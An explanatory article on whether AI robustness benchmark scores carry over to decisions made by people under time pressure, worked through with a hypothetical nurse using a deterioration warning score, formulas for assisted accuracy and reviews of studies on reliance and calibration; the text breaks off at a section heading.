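# Do robustness results from AI benchmarks hold when people make the final decision under time pressure?

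## What robustness tests measure, and what changes when a person decides

A robustness test measures how well an AI model keeps its accuracy when its inputs change. Developers run the model on a standard set of cases, run it again on cases that they have altered or collected elsewhere, and compare the two scores. Usually no user takes part. In hospitals, at borders and in air defence, however, the model often only advises, and a person makes the final decision within minutes or even seconds. That person may catch the model's errors, but may also reject its correct advice or follow it into a mistake that they would not have made alone. The test therefore does not measure how robust the final decision is, and what it would mean for the model's result to carry over to that decision needs careful definition.

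### The nurse and the warning score

Suppose a nurse on a hospital ward has a few minutes for each patient. The nurse records heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, and a screen shows a score for the patient's risk of clinical deterioration. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* defines clinical deterioration as an acute worsening that substantially raises the patient's short-term risk of death or serious harm. After seeing the score, the nurse decides whether to call the emergency team, the clinicians who come to the bedside.

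Such scores predate their AI versions. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for each vital sign and recommends calling the team at seven points or more. An AI version replaces the sum with a model trained on past records to recognize patterns that tend to precede death or transfer to intensive care. In both versions, the score is advisory. Staff should also call for help when a patient worries them despite a low score, according to *Exploring Ward Registered Nurses' Emotional Responses When Caring for Clinically Deteriorating Patients*.

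Now suppose that the hospital can choose between two AI models, A and B. On standard cases both are right 90% of the time. On altered cases model A falls to 70% and model B to 85%. (These figures, like all the figures for this nurse, are invented for the arithmetic. Both test sets contain as many patients who needed the team as patients who did not.)

### What the test alters

Robustness is how little a model's accuracy falls when its inputs change from the standard test set to altered or unfamiliar ones. If two models score the same on the standard set, but model A then loses 20 percentage points on the changed inputs and model B loses 5, B is more robust. A distribution shift is the difference between the cases a model was built or tested on and the cases it is now given.

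A robustness figure measures performance under a particular change in the input. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, define robustness as reliable performance under *specified* changes in the input, and focus on whether performance stays within an acceptable tolerance. The hospital could infer little from Model B's 85% on patients with noisy sensor readings about how B performs on patients from another country.

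Testers specify several kinds of change. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) sorted the medical literature into eight concepts of robustness. Some, such as robustness to errors in the training labels, mainly concern how developers build a model. The ones that matter most to the nurse concern the input the model receives on the ward.

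The simplest robustness tests use degraded data, such as a noisy oxygen reading from a slipped finger clip or a missing blood test result. Others test the model on a new population or site. For example, a model built on one hospital's patients may be tested at a hospital with older patients, different scanners or a different mix of admissions.

Misleading cues are harder to spot. A model can learn a spurious correlation, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it. If doctors at the hospital where the model was trained order blood tests at 3 a.m. only for patients who worry them, the hour of the test predicts deterioration well. At a hospital that tests everyone at 3 a.m., the same cue would mark every patient as high-risk.

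The last kind is deliberate manipulation, in which an attacker changes an input to make the model give the wrong output, usually while trying to hide the change from people. Balendran and colleagues found examples involving diagnostic images, heart traces and the wording of clinical notes. Such attacks are less likely on an ordinary ward than at a border or in air defence, where somebody has a reason to deceive the system.

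The final decision depends a good deal on whether the person can notice the alteration. The nurse can see that a clip has slipped, but a manipulated heart trace may look normal to everyone in the room, and an unfamiliar kind of patient may be as new to the nurse as to the model. A test of the model alone counts every error equally, however easy it would be for a person to catch.

Official definitions of robustness allow for the person who makes the decision but don't explicitly include one. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition from an international standard: a system is robust if it continues to perform as well as before when circumstances vary. Whether the usual test is enough depends on what "system" means. It is enough if the system is only the model, but if the system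 also includes the nurse using it, the test leaves out the person who makes the decision. NIST (2025) moved towards the wider reading with the term "contextual robustness", which counts real-world contexts and users' expectations among the circumstances. It also separates model testing, which uses a fixed set of prompts, from field testing, in which people use the application in realistic settings. The robustness rule of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, also covers errors and faults that arise from a system's interaction with people, and deals with manipulated inputs separately, under cybersecurity.

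### Three accuracies and two orders of work

When a person makes the final decision with an AI's help, there are three different accuracies to measure. AI-alone accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right when evaluators score its output directly. The 90%, 70% and 85% above are AI-alone accuracies. Unaided accuracy is the share people get right without the AI. Suppose the nurse, with no score on the screen, is right about 80% of standard patients and 75% of altered ones. Assisted accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when the nurse can see the score. Only assisted accuracy describes what happens to the patients, and it can't be calculated from the other two.

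With only a few minutes per patient, a nurse may be less accurate with AI advice than without it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) explains that in theory advice cannot hurt, because the person can always ignore it. But this assumes that the nurse knows which advice to ignore and that reading and weighing it takes no time or effort. Neither assumption is safe when time is so short.

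The order of events also matters. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes two common arrangements. In the AI-first arrangement, the person sees the recommendation and then accepts or rejects it. In the human-first arrangement, the person makes a provisional decision, then sees the recommendation and may revise the decision. Evaluators can use the provisional decisions to measure unaided accuracy on the same patients, but making them adds a step for the nurse. Most warning scores on a ward are AI-first in practice, because the number is already on the screen when the nurse reaches the bed.

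Overreliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong. These errors can be counted, as when the AI gives a deteriorating patient a low risk score and the nurse does not call for help. Automation bias, one possible cause of such errors, is the tendency to accept automated advice, or to miss what the automation fails to flag, instead of checking other evidence. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse that output.

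A decision can count as overreliance without reflecting much bias. For example, a nurse may examine the patient properly, find nothing alarming, and agree with a low score that turns out to be wrong. The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, lowers assisted accuracy just as much, and a nurse who has learned to distrust the score will make it often.

### Time pressure and high stakes

*Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019) adopts a distinction from psychology between time constraints and time pressure. Any task with a deadline has a time constraint, but the deadline creates time pressure only if it causes stress that the person feels a need to cope with. A limit of an hour per patient would constrain the nurse without creating time pressure. The study protocol also shows one way to choose a limit that does create it. Clinicians in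 earlier work had needed an average of 6.1 minutes per question, so van der Vegt and colleagues set limits of 3, 6 and 9 minutes. They estimated that the 3-minute limit would create pressure on 84% of questions and the 6-minute limit on half.

Time pressure here means a limit on viewing time, answering time or time per case that is short enough to change how people decide. The changes are fairly well known from psychology. People under pressure search less deeply, use fewer pieces of information and give more weight to bad signs, as van der Vegt and colleagues recount. This need not make every decision worse. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study of ambulance crews and other emergency clinicians, points out that acute stress can sharpen attention in people who judge they have the resources to cope, and tends to impair memory and organisation in those who judge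 they do not.

The time limit can fall at different points. The nurse may get only a glance at the patient before the score appears, which leaves little to set against the advice. Or the nurse may see the patient for long enough but have to decide within seconds of seeing the score, which leaves no time to check it. Hou and colleagues rightly separate these two cases. Under a heavy caseload, no single patient has a time limit, but every minute spent with one is taken from the others, so the nurse has to judge when to stop looking.

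When the stakes are high, overall accuracy can be a poor measure. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) covers 362,926 hospital stays. In 4.6% of them, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. A score that rated everyone "low risk" would have been right about more than 95% of the stays but would have missed all of these patients. The test sets for models A and B therefore have to contain equal numbers of patients who deteriorate and patients who don't. Otherwise, a model with 90% accuracy would be less accurate than one that rated everyone low risk.

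The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. If the nurse misses an emergency, the patient may die. An unnecessary call does less harm, but *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* notes that a call without a proper clinical reason pulls a whole multidisciplinary team away from other work. False alarms are also very common. Edelson and colleagues compared two alarm thresholds, and even at the stricter one, fewer than one in four readings above the threshold were followed by deterioration within 24 hours, whichever score they used. They warn that staff are likely to ignore a tool with many false alarms. When that happens, false alarms begin to cause missed emergencies. NIST wants measures of accuracy to consider both false positives and false negatives, and evaluators to bear in mind that some failures do more harm than others.

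### What "transfer" can mean

To say that a robustness result transfers to the nurse's decisions could mean any of three things.

- *Transfer of level*: assisted accuracy on altered inputs matches AI-alone accuracy. With model B, the nurse is right about 85% of altered patients.
- *Transfer of ranking*: the more robust model gives the better final decisions. The nurse does better on altered patients with B than with A.
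- *Transfer of loss*: final decisions lose no more accuracy than the model does. Between standard and altered patients the nurse loses at most 20 points with A and at most 5 with B.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Whether that happens depends on how often the nurse keeps correct advice and how often the nurse corrects wrong advice. A short formula in the formal models uses these rates to calculate assisted accuracy. For example, in a group of 200 standard patients and 200 altered ones, models A and B are each correct for 180 of the standard patients. A is correct for 140 of the altered patients, and B for 170.

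In the first situation, the nurse keeps nine in ten correct pieces of advice and corrects half of the wrong ones, whatever the kind of patient. On standard patients, this gives 162 plus 10 correct decisions, or 86%. On altered patients, 78% of decisions are correct with A and 84% with B. The ranking transfers, and so does the loss, since decision accuracy falls by 8 points with A and 2 with B. The level does not transfer, but that is not always bad, because the nurse does better than the model with A on altered patients.

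The second situation differs only in the errors that the models make on altered patients. Model A's errors are obvious, such as a low score for a patient who is clearly struggling to breathe, and the nurse corrects 70% of them. Model B makes fewer errors, but they look plausible, and the nurse corrects only 30%. Assisted accuracy is now 84% with A and 81% with B, so the nurse makes better decisions with the less robust model. Loss still transfers, though barely for B, where the model and the decisions both lose 5 points.

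In the third case, the nurse knows the standard patients well, keeps all the correct advice and corrects 8 of the 20 errors, reaching 94% accuracy. The altered patients come from a specialty the nurse has never worked in, the ward is full, and the nurse follows every score. Level transfers perfectly, at 70% with A and 85% with B, and ranking transfers too. Loss does not transfer, because the accuracy of the decisions falls by 24 points with A and 9 with B, more than the models' own accuracy does. The nurse would have done better without A, since unaided accuracy on the altered patients was 75%.

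| Situation | Standard patients, either model | Altered patients, model A | Altered patients, model B | Level | Ranking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 70% | 85% | | | |
| Steady nurse | 86% | 78% | 84% | fails | holds | holds |
| A's errors glaring, B's plausible | 86% | 84% | 81% | fails | fails | holds |
| Nurse follows every score on altered patients | 94% | 70% | 85% | holds | holds | fails |

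Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A hospital that has to buy one of the two models needs only the ranking claim. A regulator that wants to set a minimum for decisions on unfamiliar patients, and has only the model's test score, needs the level claim. A hospital that is satisfied with the system's results on one ward and wants to extend it to another needs the loss claim.

Whether each claim holds can also depend on the measure. The steady nurse makes 44 errors on the altered patients with model A and 32 with model B. The errors with A could be 4 missed emergencies and 40 needless calls, and those with B 24 missed emergencies and 8 needless calls. B is still the better choice by accuracy. But if one missed emergency counts as much as ten needless calls, the weighted errors total 80 with A and 248 with B, so A is the better choice and the ranking does not transfer.

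## Formal models of how model errors reach the final decision

Two rates determined the outcome in the nurse's three situations. Accuracy on correct advice, q_c, is the share of final decisions that are right when the AI was right, so a nurse with a high q_c rarely rejects a correct score. Accuracy on wrong advice, q_w, is the share that are right when the AI was wrong, so a nurse with a high q_w catches most of the wrong scores.

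### Assisted accuracy as a weighted average

Call AI-alone accuracy a and assisted accuracy T. The AI is right in a share a of the cases, and the nurse then decides correctly at the rate q_c. It is wrong in the remaining share, 1 − a, and the nurse then decides correctly at the rate q_w. Adding the two groups gives

T = a·q_c + (1 − a)·q_w

This is an accounting identity that assumes nothing about how people behave. It holds for any person and any AI, provided that every piece of advice and every decision is either right or wrong. However, it is risky to assume that values of q_c and q_w from one setting will hold in another.

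Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, had already applied a version of the formula to decision aids such as expert systems. They noted that a person who rejects the advice must still solve the problem in the time that remains. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, 60%. The user accepts half of the advice, regardless of whether it is correct, and after a rejection has so little time left that accuracy drops to 40%. Together they get 55% right, which is worse than either would do alone. If the user can partly tell good advice from bad, and accepts 70% of the correct advice but only 30% of the wrong, they get 66% right. This is better than the user would do alone, but worse than the 70% from accepting all the advice.

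Whether rejecting wrong advice is enough to make the decision correct depends on the number of options. A nurse who can only call the team or not call it is right whenever they reject wrong advice. A doctor choosing among ten diagnoses must still find the correct one, so a short time limit can lower q_w even when the doctor spots the error.

Evaluators also cannot replace the two rates with a single figure for how often people follow the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. These people get every decision right if they reject only wrong advice, but just a third right if they reject only correct advice.

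### Splitting a loss between the AI and the person

Let 0 stand for standard inputs and 1 for altered ones. The change in assisted accuracy between them is

T1 − T0 = (a1 − a0)(q_c0 − q_w0) + a1(q_c1 − q_c0) + (1 − a1)(q_w1 − q_w0)

The a1 − a0 term is the loss from the AI. When the AI gets a case wrong that it would otherwise have got right, the nurse's chance of deciding correctly drops from q_c to q_w, so the loss in final accuracy on that case is only the difference between the two rates. The q_c1 − q_c0 term is the change in how often the nurse keeps correct advice, weighted by the share of advice that is still correct. The q_w1 − q_w0 term is the change in how often the nurse catches errors, weighted by the AI's error rate on altered inputs.

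A robustness test measures a1 − a0. It gives no information about how either of the nurse's rates changes.

The nurse who caught 8 of the 20 errors on standard patients followed every score on altered ones. With model A, decision accuracy fell by 24 points. The model's own 20-point loss accounts for 12 of these (20 × 0.6), and the other 12 come from the nurse no longer catching errors. With model B, decision accuracy fell by 9 points. The model's 5-point loss accounts for 3 of these (5 × 0.6), and the other 6 come from the nurse. A hospital that looked only at model B's small loss would have missed the larger part of the fall in decision accuracy.

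However, these shares depend on the order of the changes, which is a convention. The formula above changes the AI first and the nurse second. In the reverse order, the AI would account for 20 of model A's 24 points and the nurse for 4. The total is the same either way, but an evaluator who reports a split should state the order.

### How much of a robustness gain gets through

On altered patients, if the nurse's rates are the same with both AIs, the difference in assisted accuracy is the difference in AI-alone accuracy multiplied by the pass-through rate, q_c − q_w.

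A robustness gain carries over to final decisions at a known rate only if q_c and q_w stay the same for both AIs, for standard and altered inputs, and under the time limits of both the study and the ward. Each of these conditions can fail separately. The AIs may make different kinds of error, the nurse may know less about the altered patients, and a nurse with ten minutes in a study may check things that a nurse with two minutes on the ward cannot.

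As a hypothetical example, suppose the nurse's q_c is 0.95 and q_w is 0.50 on altered patients. Assisted accuracy is then 81.5% with model A and 88.25% with model B. The pass-through rate is 0.45, so a 15-point gain in the AI's accuracy raises the accuracy of the final decisions by 6.75 points.

| Altered patients | q_c | q_w | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 81.5% |
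| Model B, same rates | 0.95 | 0.50 | 88.25% |
| Model B, nurse hardly ever catches an error | 0.95 | 0.05 | 81.5% |
| Model B, nurse rejects more correct advice | 0.87 | 0.50 | about 81.5% |
| Model B avoids only errors the nurse would have caught | 0.95 | 0 | 80.75% |
| Model B avoids only errors the nurse would have missed | 0.95 | 1 | 95.75% |

Model B's advantage disappears if q_w falls to 0.05, which would mean that the nurse has almost stopped catching errors. It also disappears if q_c falls from 0.95 to 0.87, which would mean that the nurse has become a little too suspicious of correct advice. This much smaller change has the same effect because correct advice is far more common than wrong advice.

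In the last two rows of the table, the nurse treats each kind of error as before. Model A makes 30 errors per 100 altered patients, and the nurse catches 15 of them. Model B gets 15 of those 30 patients right. If those are the 15 errors the nurse would have caught, the nurse catches none of Model B's remaining errors, and the final decisions are slightly worse than with Model A. If they are the 15 the nurse would have missed, the accuracy of the final decisions rises by more than 14 points. Model B's robustness score is 85% in both cases.

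So q_c and q_w are averages over many types of case, and they can change when the mix of cases changes, even if nobody behaves differently. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a formal model by Donahue and others that accounts for this. It groups cases into types, each with its own error rates for the person, the AI and the two together, and averages over the types. Robustness tests should therefore report which cases an AI gets wrong as well as how many.

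The two rates also tend to move in opposite directions. In a two-option decision, a nurse who becomes more willing to follow any advice raises q_c and lowers q_w. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which roughly this happened. The AI was right on 75% of trials, and the four ways of presenting its advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following an AI too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell correct advice from wrong. A change to the screen that corrects only how often the nurse follows the AI may raise assisted accuracy but still make the nurse less likely to catch the AI's errors.

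### Full deference, no deference, and what the formula leaves out

At one extreme, the nurse follows the AI's score for every patient. Then q_c is 1, q_w is 0, and assisted accuracy equals AI-alone accuracy. The benchmark result transfers exactly, in level, ranking and loss. But the nurse corrects none of the AI's errors, so a hospital should not want perfect transfer for its own sake.

At the other extreme, the nurse ignores the AI. Assisted accuracy then equals unaided accuracy whichever AI the hospital buys, and nothing transfers.

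The rates can mislead at this second extreme. Suppose that the nurse ignores model A, and that of 100 altered patients, the nurse is right about 60 of the 70 that A gets right and 15 of the 30 that A gets wrong. This happens easily if some patients are harder for everyone. An evaluator would calculate a q_c of 0.86 and a q_w of 0.50, and would predict that model B adds about 5 points, when in fact it would add none. A gap between the two rates does not prove that the AI influenced anyone, so evaluators have to measure results with each AI rather than extrapolate from one.

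The formula also has no term for delay, so a correct decision to call the emergency team counts as correct even if the nurse took ten minutes to make it. It doesn't distinguish a missed emergency from a needless call either, although evaluators can separate the two by calculating T separately for patients who need the team and patients who don't. Graded judgments are harder to fit in. A nurse who sees a middling score may decide to come back in fifteen minutes, which is neither accepting nor rejecting the advice. Finally, the formula takes q_c and q_w as given, and predicting them requires a theory of why people accept advice.

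### Accepting advice to save effort

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, offer such a theory. The person sees the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, and either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake costs β points, and solving the case costs λ points of time or effort. The person is equally accurate on every case they solve (call this accuracy h), believes the AI's stated confidence, and always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. It follows that the person accepts whenever the AI's confidence is at least

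h − λ/(1 + β)

In the setting that Bansal and colleagues tested, the person always solves cases correctly, a mistake deducts 1 point, and solving a case deducts half a point. The person therefore accepts any recommendation with at least 75% confidence. The AI's accuracy matters only for those recommendations, because the person discards the rest. An AI can be the better partner if it gives up some accuracy on cases the person would solve anyway and becomes more confident and reliable on the others.

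Time pressure increases the penalty for solving a case and makes the person less accurate when they try. Both effects lower the threshold, the confidence the AI needs for the person to accept its answer. If the nurse is right about 75% of altered patients and the penalties are unchanged, the threshold drops to 50%. An AI's confidence in the likelier of two answers is never below 50%, so the nurse would accept everything and assisted accuracy would equal AI-alone accuracy. Higher stakes raise the threshold, which goes back up to 70% if the penalty for a mistake is 9 points.

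In this account, the AI's errors reach the patient when its confidence is high. If an altered input makes the AI wrong but leaves its confidence low, the nurse spends some effort and catches the error. Two AIs with the same accuracy on altered inputs could therefore differ a great deal in how many of their errors reach the patient.

The theory is logically sound, but real data provide little support for it. Bansal and colleagues compared simple classifiers trained in the usual way with others trained to maximise the expected payoff of person and AI together. On a synthetic dataset designed to show the effect, the second method raised a linear classifier's achieved payoff from 0.593 to 0.654, even though its accuracy fell by more than 16 points. On all four real datasets (two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital), the achieved payoff fell. On the hospital data it fell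 from 0.800 to 0.765, although the expected payoff rose. An exhaustive search on reduced versions of the hospital and reoffending data did find classifiers with a higher achieved payoff, but the gains were under 0.01. No people took part in these experiments. Real users may misjudge the AI's confidence, and that confidence may be least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

There is some evidence from people that a better AI can make a worse team. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 user study by Bansal and others in which improving the AI reduced the team's performance. The full title of that study, which begins *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, mentions a trade-off between performance and compatibility. Such a trade-off could arise if, for example, a nurse has learned where the old AI goes wrong and checks those cases. If an update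 is better on average but makes mistakes in new places, the nurse misses them and q_w falls.

Incentives may push q_w the same way. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the operations researcher Gérard Cachon argues that the better an AI becomes, the more it costs an employer to motivate staff to inspect its output. Careful review rarely finds anything, so people reasonably put less effort into it. On altered patients, the nurse would have an error to catch in 30 of every 100 cases with model A, and in 15 with model B. If Cachon is right, q_w depends partly on a, and the pass-through rate for model A is the wrong one to use for model B. His argument doesn't establish how large this effect is, which would have to be measured.

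### Evidence that the person and the AI share

Checking helps only if the nurse has information that the AI lacks or has misread. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory around this idea. It treats the evidence about a case as a set of cues, such as a fast pulse or a grey complexion. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and the *overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. Each side adds up its cues into a log-likelihood ratio, a number whose sign shows which answer the evidence favours and whose size shows how strongly. The person then takes a weighted sum of the two numbers and chooses the answer that its sign indicates.

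The weights depend on the person's awareness of the overlap and their trust in the AI. Trust is a factor that multiplies the weight of the AI's number, and it equals 1 when the person doesn't discount that number at all. Someone with full awareness and a trust of 1 never does worse than the better of the two sources. Someone who treats the AI's evidence as entirely new commits *correlation neglect*. For example, if a fast pulse has both alarmed the nurse and raised the score, a nurse who takes the score as independent confirmation counts the pulse twice.

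Kong and colleagues show that double-counting can make people less accurate with the AI than without it, and that over part of the range where this happens, a stronger AI reduces their accuracy further. If a person neglects the overlap entirely, the AI makes them less accurate only when the overlap is greater than 1 minus half the trust and the AI is weaker than the person.

Their formulas also show how large the harm can be. One example is a person who is right 76% of the time alone, has a trust of 1, and shares nine-tenths of the AI's cues. As the AI's own accuracy rises from 50%, which is pure guessing, to about 65%, assisted accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.1%. It then rises, returning to 76% once the AI reaches about 74%. The paradox therefore lowers assisted accuracy by less than one percentage point in this example. It also would not reverse the order of the nurse's two AIs. For a nurse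 with a trust of 1 who is correct for 75% of altered patients, assisted accuracy stops falling before the AI reaches 66% at any fixed overlap, and model A is already at 70%.

Kong and colleagues fitted their theory to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AIs. Accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with an AI. The workers' trust was only 0.285, so the AI would have caused harm only if the overlap had exceeded about 0.86. The measured overlaps were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The fit also ruled out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely. Their main mistake was giving the AI too little weight. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, and the workers who used it were right 85.1% of the time.

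With the weaker AI, the workers were as accurate as the AI alone and 1.4 points more accurate than a simulated rule that weighed the AI's average accuracy against the worker's confidence. Kong and colleagues attribute the workers' advantage over the rule to their reading the AI's actual answer and judging its reasoning. Time pressure would threaten this advantage by leaving workers less time to do either.

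When inputs are altered, the theory's weak point is its assumption that people know how capable the AI is. A nurse who has learned how much weight to give a warning score on standard patients has no obvious way of knowing that it deserves less weight for a patient whose inputs are altered. The person and the AI could also share more information than in ChatBench, where workers answered general questions. A nurse and a warning score use many of the same vital signs, and the radiology experiment that Wharton Human AI Research summarises found double-counting.

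Shared evidence also tends to produce shared mistakes, which limit how accurate any combination of the person and the AI can be. When both favour the wrong answer, choosing between them cannot help. The *error correlation* measures how far the two fail on the same cases, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always fail together. Suppose the nurse, who judges 75% of altered patients correctly, works with model A, and their errors are unrelated. Both are then wrong on 7.5% of these patients, so always choosing the better answer would give at most 92.5% accuracy. If model B's errors correlate with the nurse's at 0.5, both are wrong on 11.5% of patients, and the ceiling is lower, at 88.5%, even though model B is more robust than model A.

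Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim an exact limit on when a team can gain from combining two members' answers using the confidence attached to each. They assume that confidence follows a standard bell-curve model of perception. If the correlation between the members' errors is above a critical value, they argue, no such combination rule can beat the better member. When the correlation is lower, the possible gain depends on how well each member's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

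The critical correlation that Guo and colleagues calculate is hard to accept. For two equally accurate members, their formula gives 0.5 when both are guessing, but the value passes 1 once accuracy exceeds about 62% and reaches 3.2 at 80%, although no correlation can be greater than 1. In their verbal explanation, they give 0.8 for the same 80% pair. They also say that nearly perfect members would need almost no correlation, which contradicts their rule of thumb that the critical correlation roughly equals accuracy. They note that the formula is exact only near chance and leave the full derivations to an extended version. A hospital should therefore not use the formula to make decisions about a nurse who is right 80% of the time.

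The direction of the result is more believable than the figure. Across 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, Guo and colleagues found an average gain of 4.2 points for pairs below their limit, and no clear gain for pairs above it. But a rule chose between the two answers in these pairings, whereas the nurse makes that choice on the ward, so the result describes what combining the answers well could achieve. Guo and colleagues also assume that a person's confidence is equally informative throughout. They concede that fatigue may change this, and a severe time limit may well change it too.

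### Whether well-calibrated confidence is enough

Because confidence matters so much, a natural remedy is to require the AI to be calibrated as well as accurate. An AI is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk of deteriorating should deteriorate. Calibration depends on how the cases are grouped. Risk scores can match the outcomes across a whole hospital but be too low for elderly patients and too high for young ones.

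Nalisnick and colleagues assume that the person and the AI are each calibrated for their own grouping, and ask whether that calibration holds when the two work together. In one arrangement, a formula merges the person's answer with the AI's probabilities. The result stays calibrated for the AI's grouping but generally not for the person's, because the formula receives only the nurse's answer, "call" or "don't call". It doesn't receive the finer judgment behind that answer, such as the nurse's sense that patients of this sort are usually worse than they look.

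Better calibration of the AI may not improve the combined decision. Nalisnick and colleagues merged people's labels for photographs with the output of an image classifier, and varied how well calibrated the classifier was. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined result. They attribute this to the merging formula, which treats the person's answer as independent evidence even though the person and the classifier saw the same photograph. In a second test, on skin lesions, a simulated person saw only the patient's age, sex and lesion site, while the AI saw only the image. The best-calibrated AI gave the best combined result in that test.

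Another arrangement assigns each case to either the person or the AI. A hospital might use the AI's score alone for clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a nurse. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the system sorting the cases makes the best assignments only if it can identify the cases where the person is the better judge. The system generally cannot match the best possible assignment when the person's skill depends on information it cannot observe. If the nurse's advantage comes from noticing that a patient looks frightened, a system that receives only vital signs cannot identify when that advantage applies.

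Neither arrangement quite matches the ward's, where the nurse sees the score and decides. For the ward's arrangement, Nalisnick and colleagues rely on earlier studies, which found that better-calibrated confidence did not reliably lead to better decisions. They also make the generous assumption that the members are calibrated. They note that calibration is hard to verify in practice, and an AI that is calibrated on one hospital's patients may lose its calibration on another's. Most of their results are negative, and the assumption strengthens these, because if the two arrangements fall short with calibrated members, there is little reason to expect more from uncalibrated ones. A robustness test that reported calibration alongside accuracy would still not show how well the nurse will decide.

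### How accurate the AI would have to be

A hospital may want to set a tolerable final error rate and work out how accurate the AI must be on the patients it will be used for. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, attempts this with a simulation. In its main version, the final error rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by reliance, the probability that the nurse follows the AI. Reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience.

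In Tajima's simulation, a novice with highly complex tasks needs an AI accuracy of 89.4% to keep errors below 10%, and 77.9% to keep them below 20%. A nurse with ten years' experience and simple tasks needs 80.6% and 53.9%, respectively. If the first nurse were a novice with highly complex tasks, model B, which is 85% accurate on altered patients, would meet only the 20% target, and model A would meet neither.

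The simulation also gives a rough estimate of how much a drop in AI accuracy increases errors in the final decision. When AI accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the novice's predicted error rate rises from 9.4% to 26.5%, or about 17 points for a 20-point drop in accuracy. For the experienced nurse with simple tasks, it rises from 5.4% to 14.5%, or about 9 points.

The main version of Tajima's model assumes that nurses who overrule the AI are always right. In a second version, nurses who follow the AI are as accurate as the AI, and nurses who overrule it have some fixed accuracy of their own. In the terms used here, q_c − q_w then equals reliance, so reliance is the pass-through rate. Better AI can no longer remove all errors, because nurses sometimes overrule it and are wrong. If experienced nurses with simple tasks are right 80% of the time on their own, their error rate stays at 8.6% even with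 a perfect AI.

These percentages should not be used as a purchasing rule, and Tajima does not offer them as one. The link between accuracy and reliance comes from nine data points in three experiments, in which 3,502 online workers predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. Tajima assumes the effects of experience and difficulty. The simulation has no term for time pressure, which Tajima lists as a limitation.

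The results are also very sensitive to how well nurses catch errors. In another variant, Tajima halves the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians accept, which lowers the AI accuracy needed for the novice's 20% target from 77.9% to 51.6%. Reducing the nurse's own accuracy from 100% to 60% raises the requirement only to 81.8%. A hospital with an AI accuracy figure for its altered patients would therefore still lack the most important number, the share of the AI's errors that its nurses catch in the time they have.

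## Tests of the model without users

Only studies with nurses can measure how many of the AI's errors nurses catch. A hospital also needs to know a, the AI's accuracy on patients with altered inputs, which testers can measure without users. The result depends on which changes testers make to the inputs, ranging from noise in an image to a reworded question.

### Corrupted photographs and unfamiliar hospitals

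The early benchmarks came from image recognition. ImageNet-C, released in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and digital noise, to a standard set of labelled photographs at five levels of severity. A program adds the corruptions without changing the correct labels, so testers can alter as many photographs as they like. But computed fog bears little resemblance to the changes in the data a model receives in a hospital.

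WILDS, from 2021, tests models on changes in the data that arise in practice. Its training and test cases come from different places, times or groups of people. In one of its datasets, a model learns to find tumour tissue on slides from several hospitals and is then tested on slides from another hospital.

Researchers who tested many models in this way often found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. When plotted against each other, the two scores lay close to a straight line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If this held everywhere, a hospital could skip the robustness test and buy the model with the best standard score. Models A and B, which are equally accurate on standard patients but 15 points apart on altered ones, would then be a rare exception.

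### Benchmarks that leave the misleading cue in place

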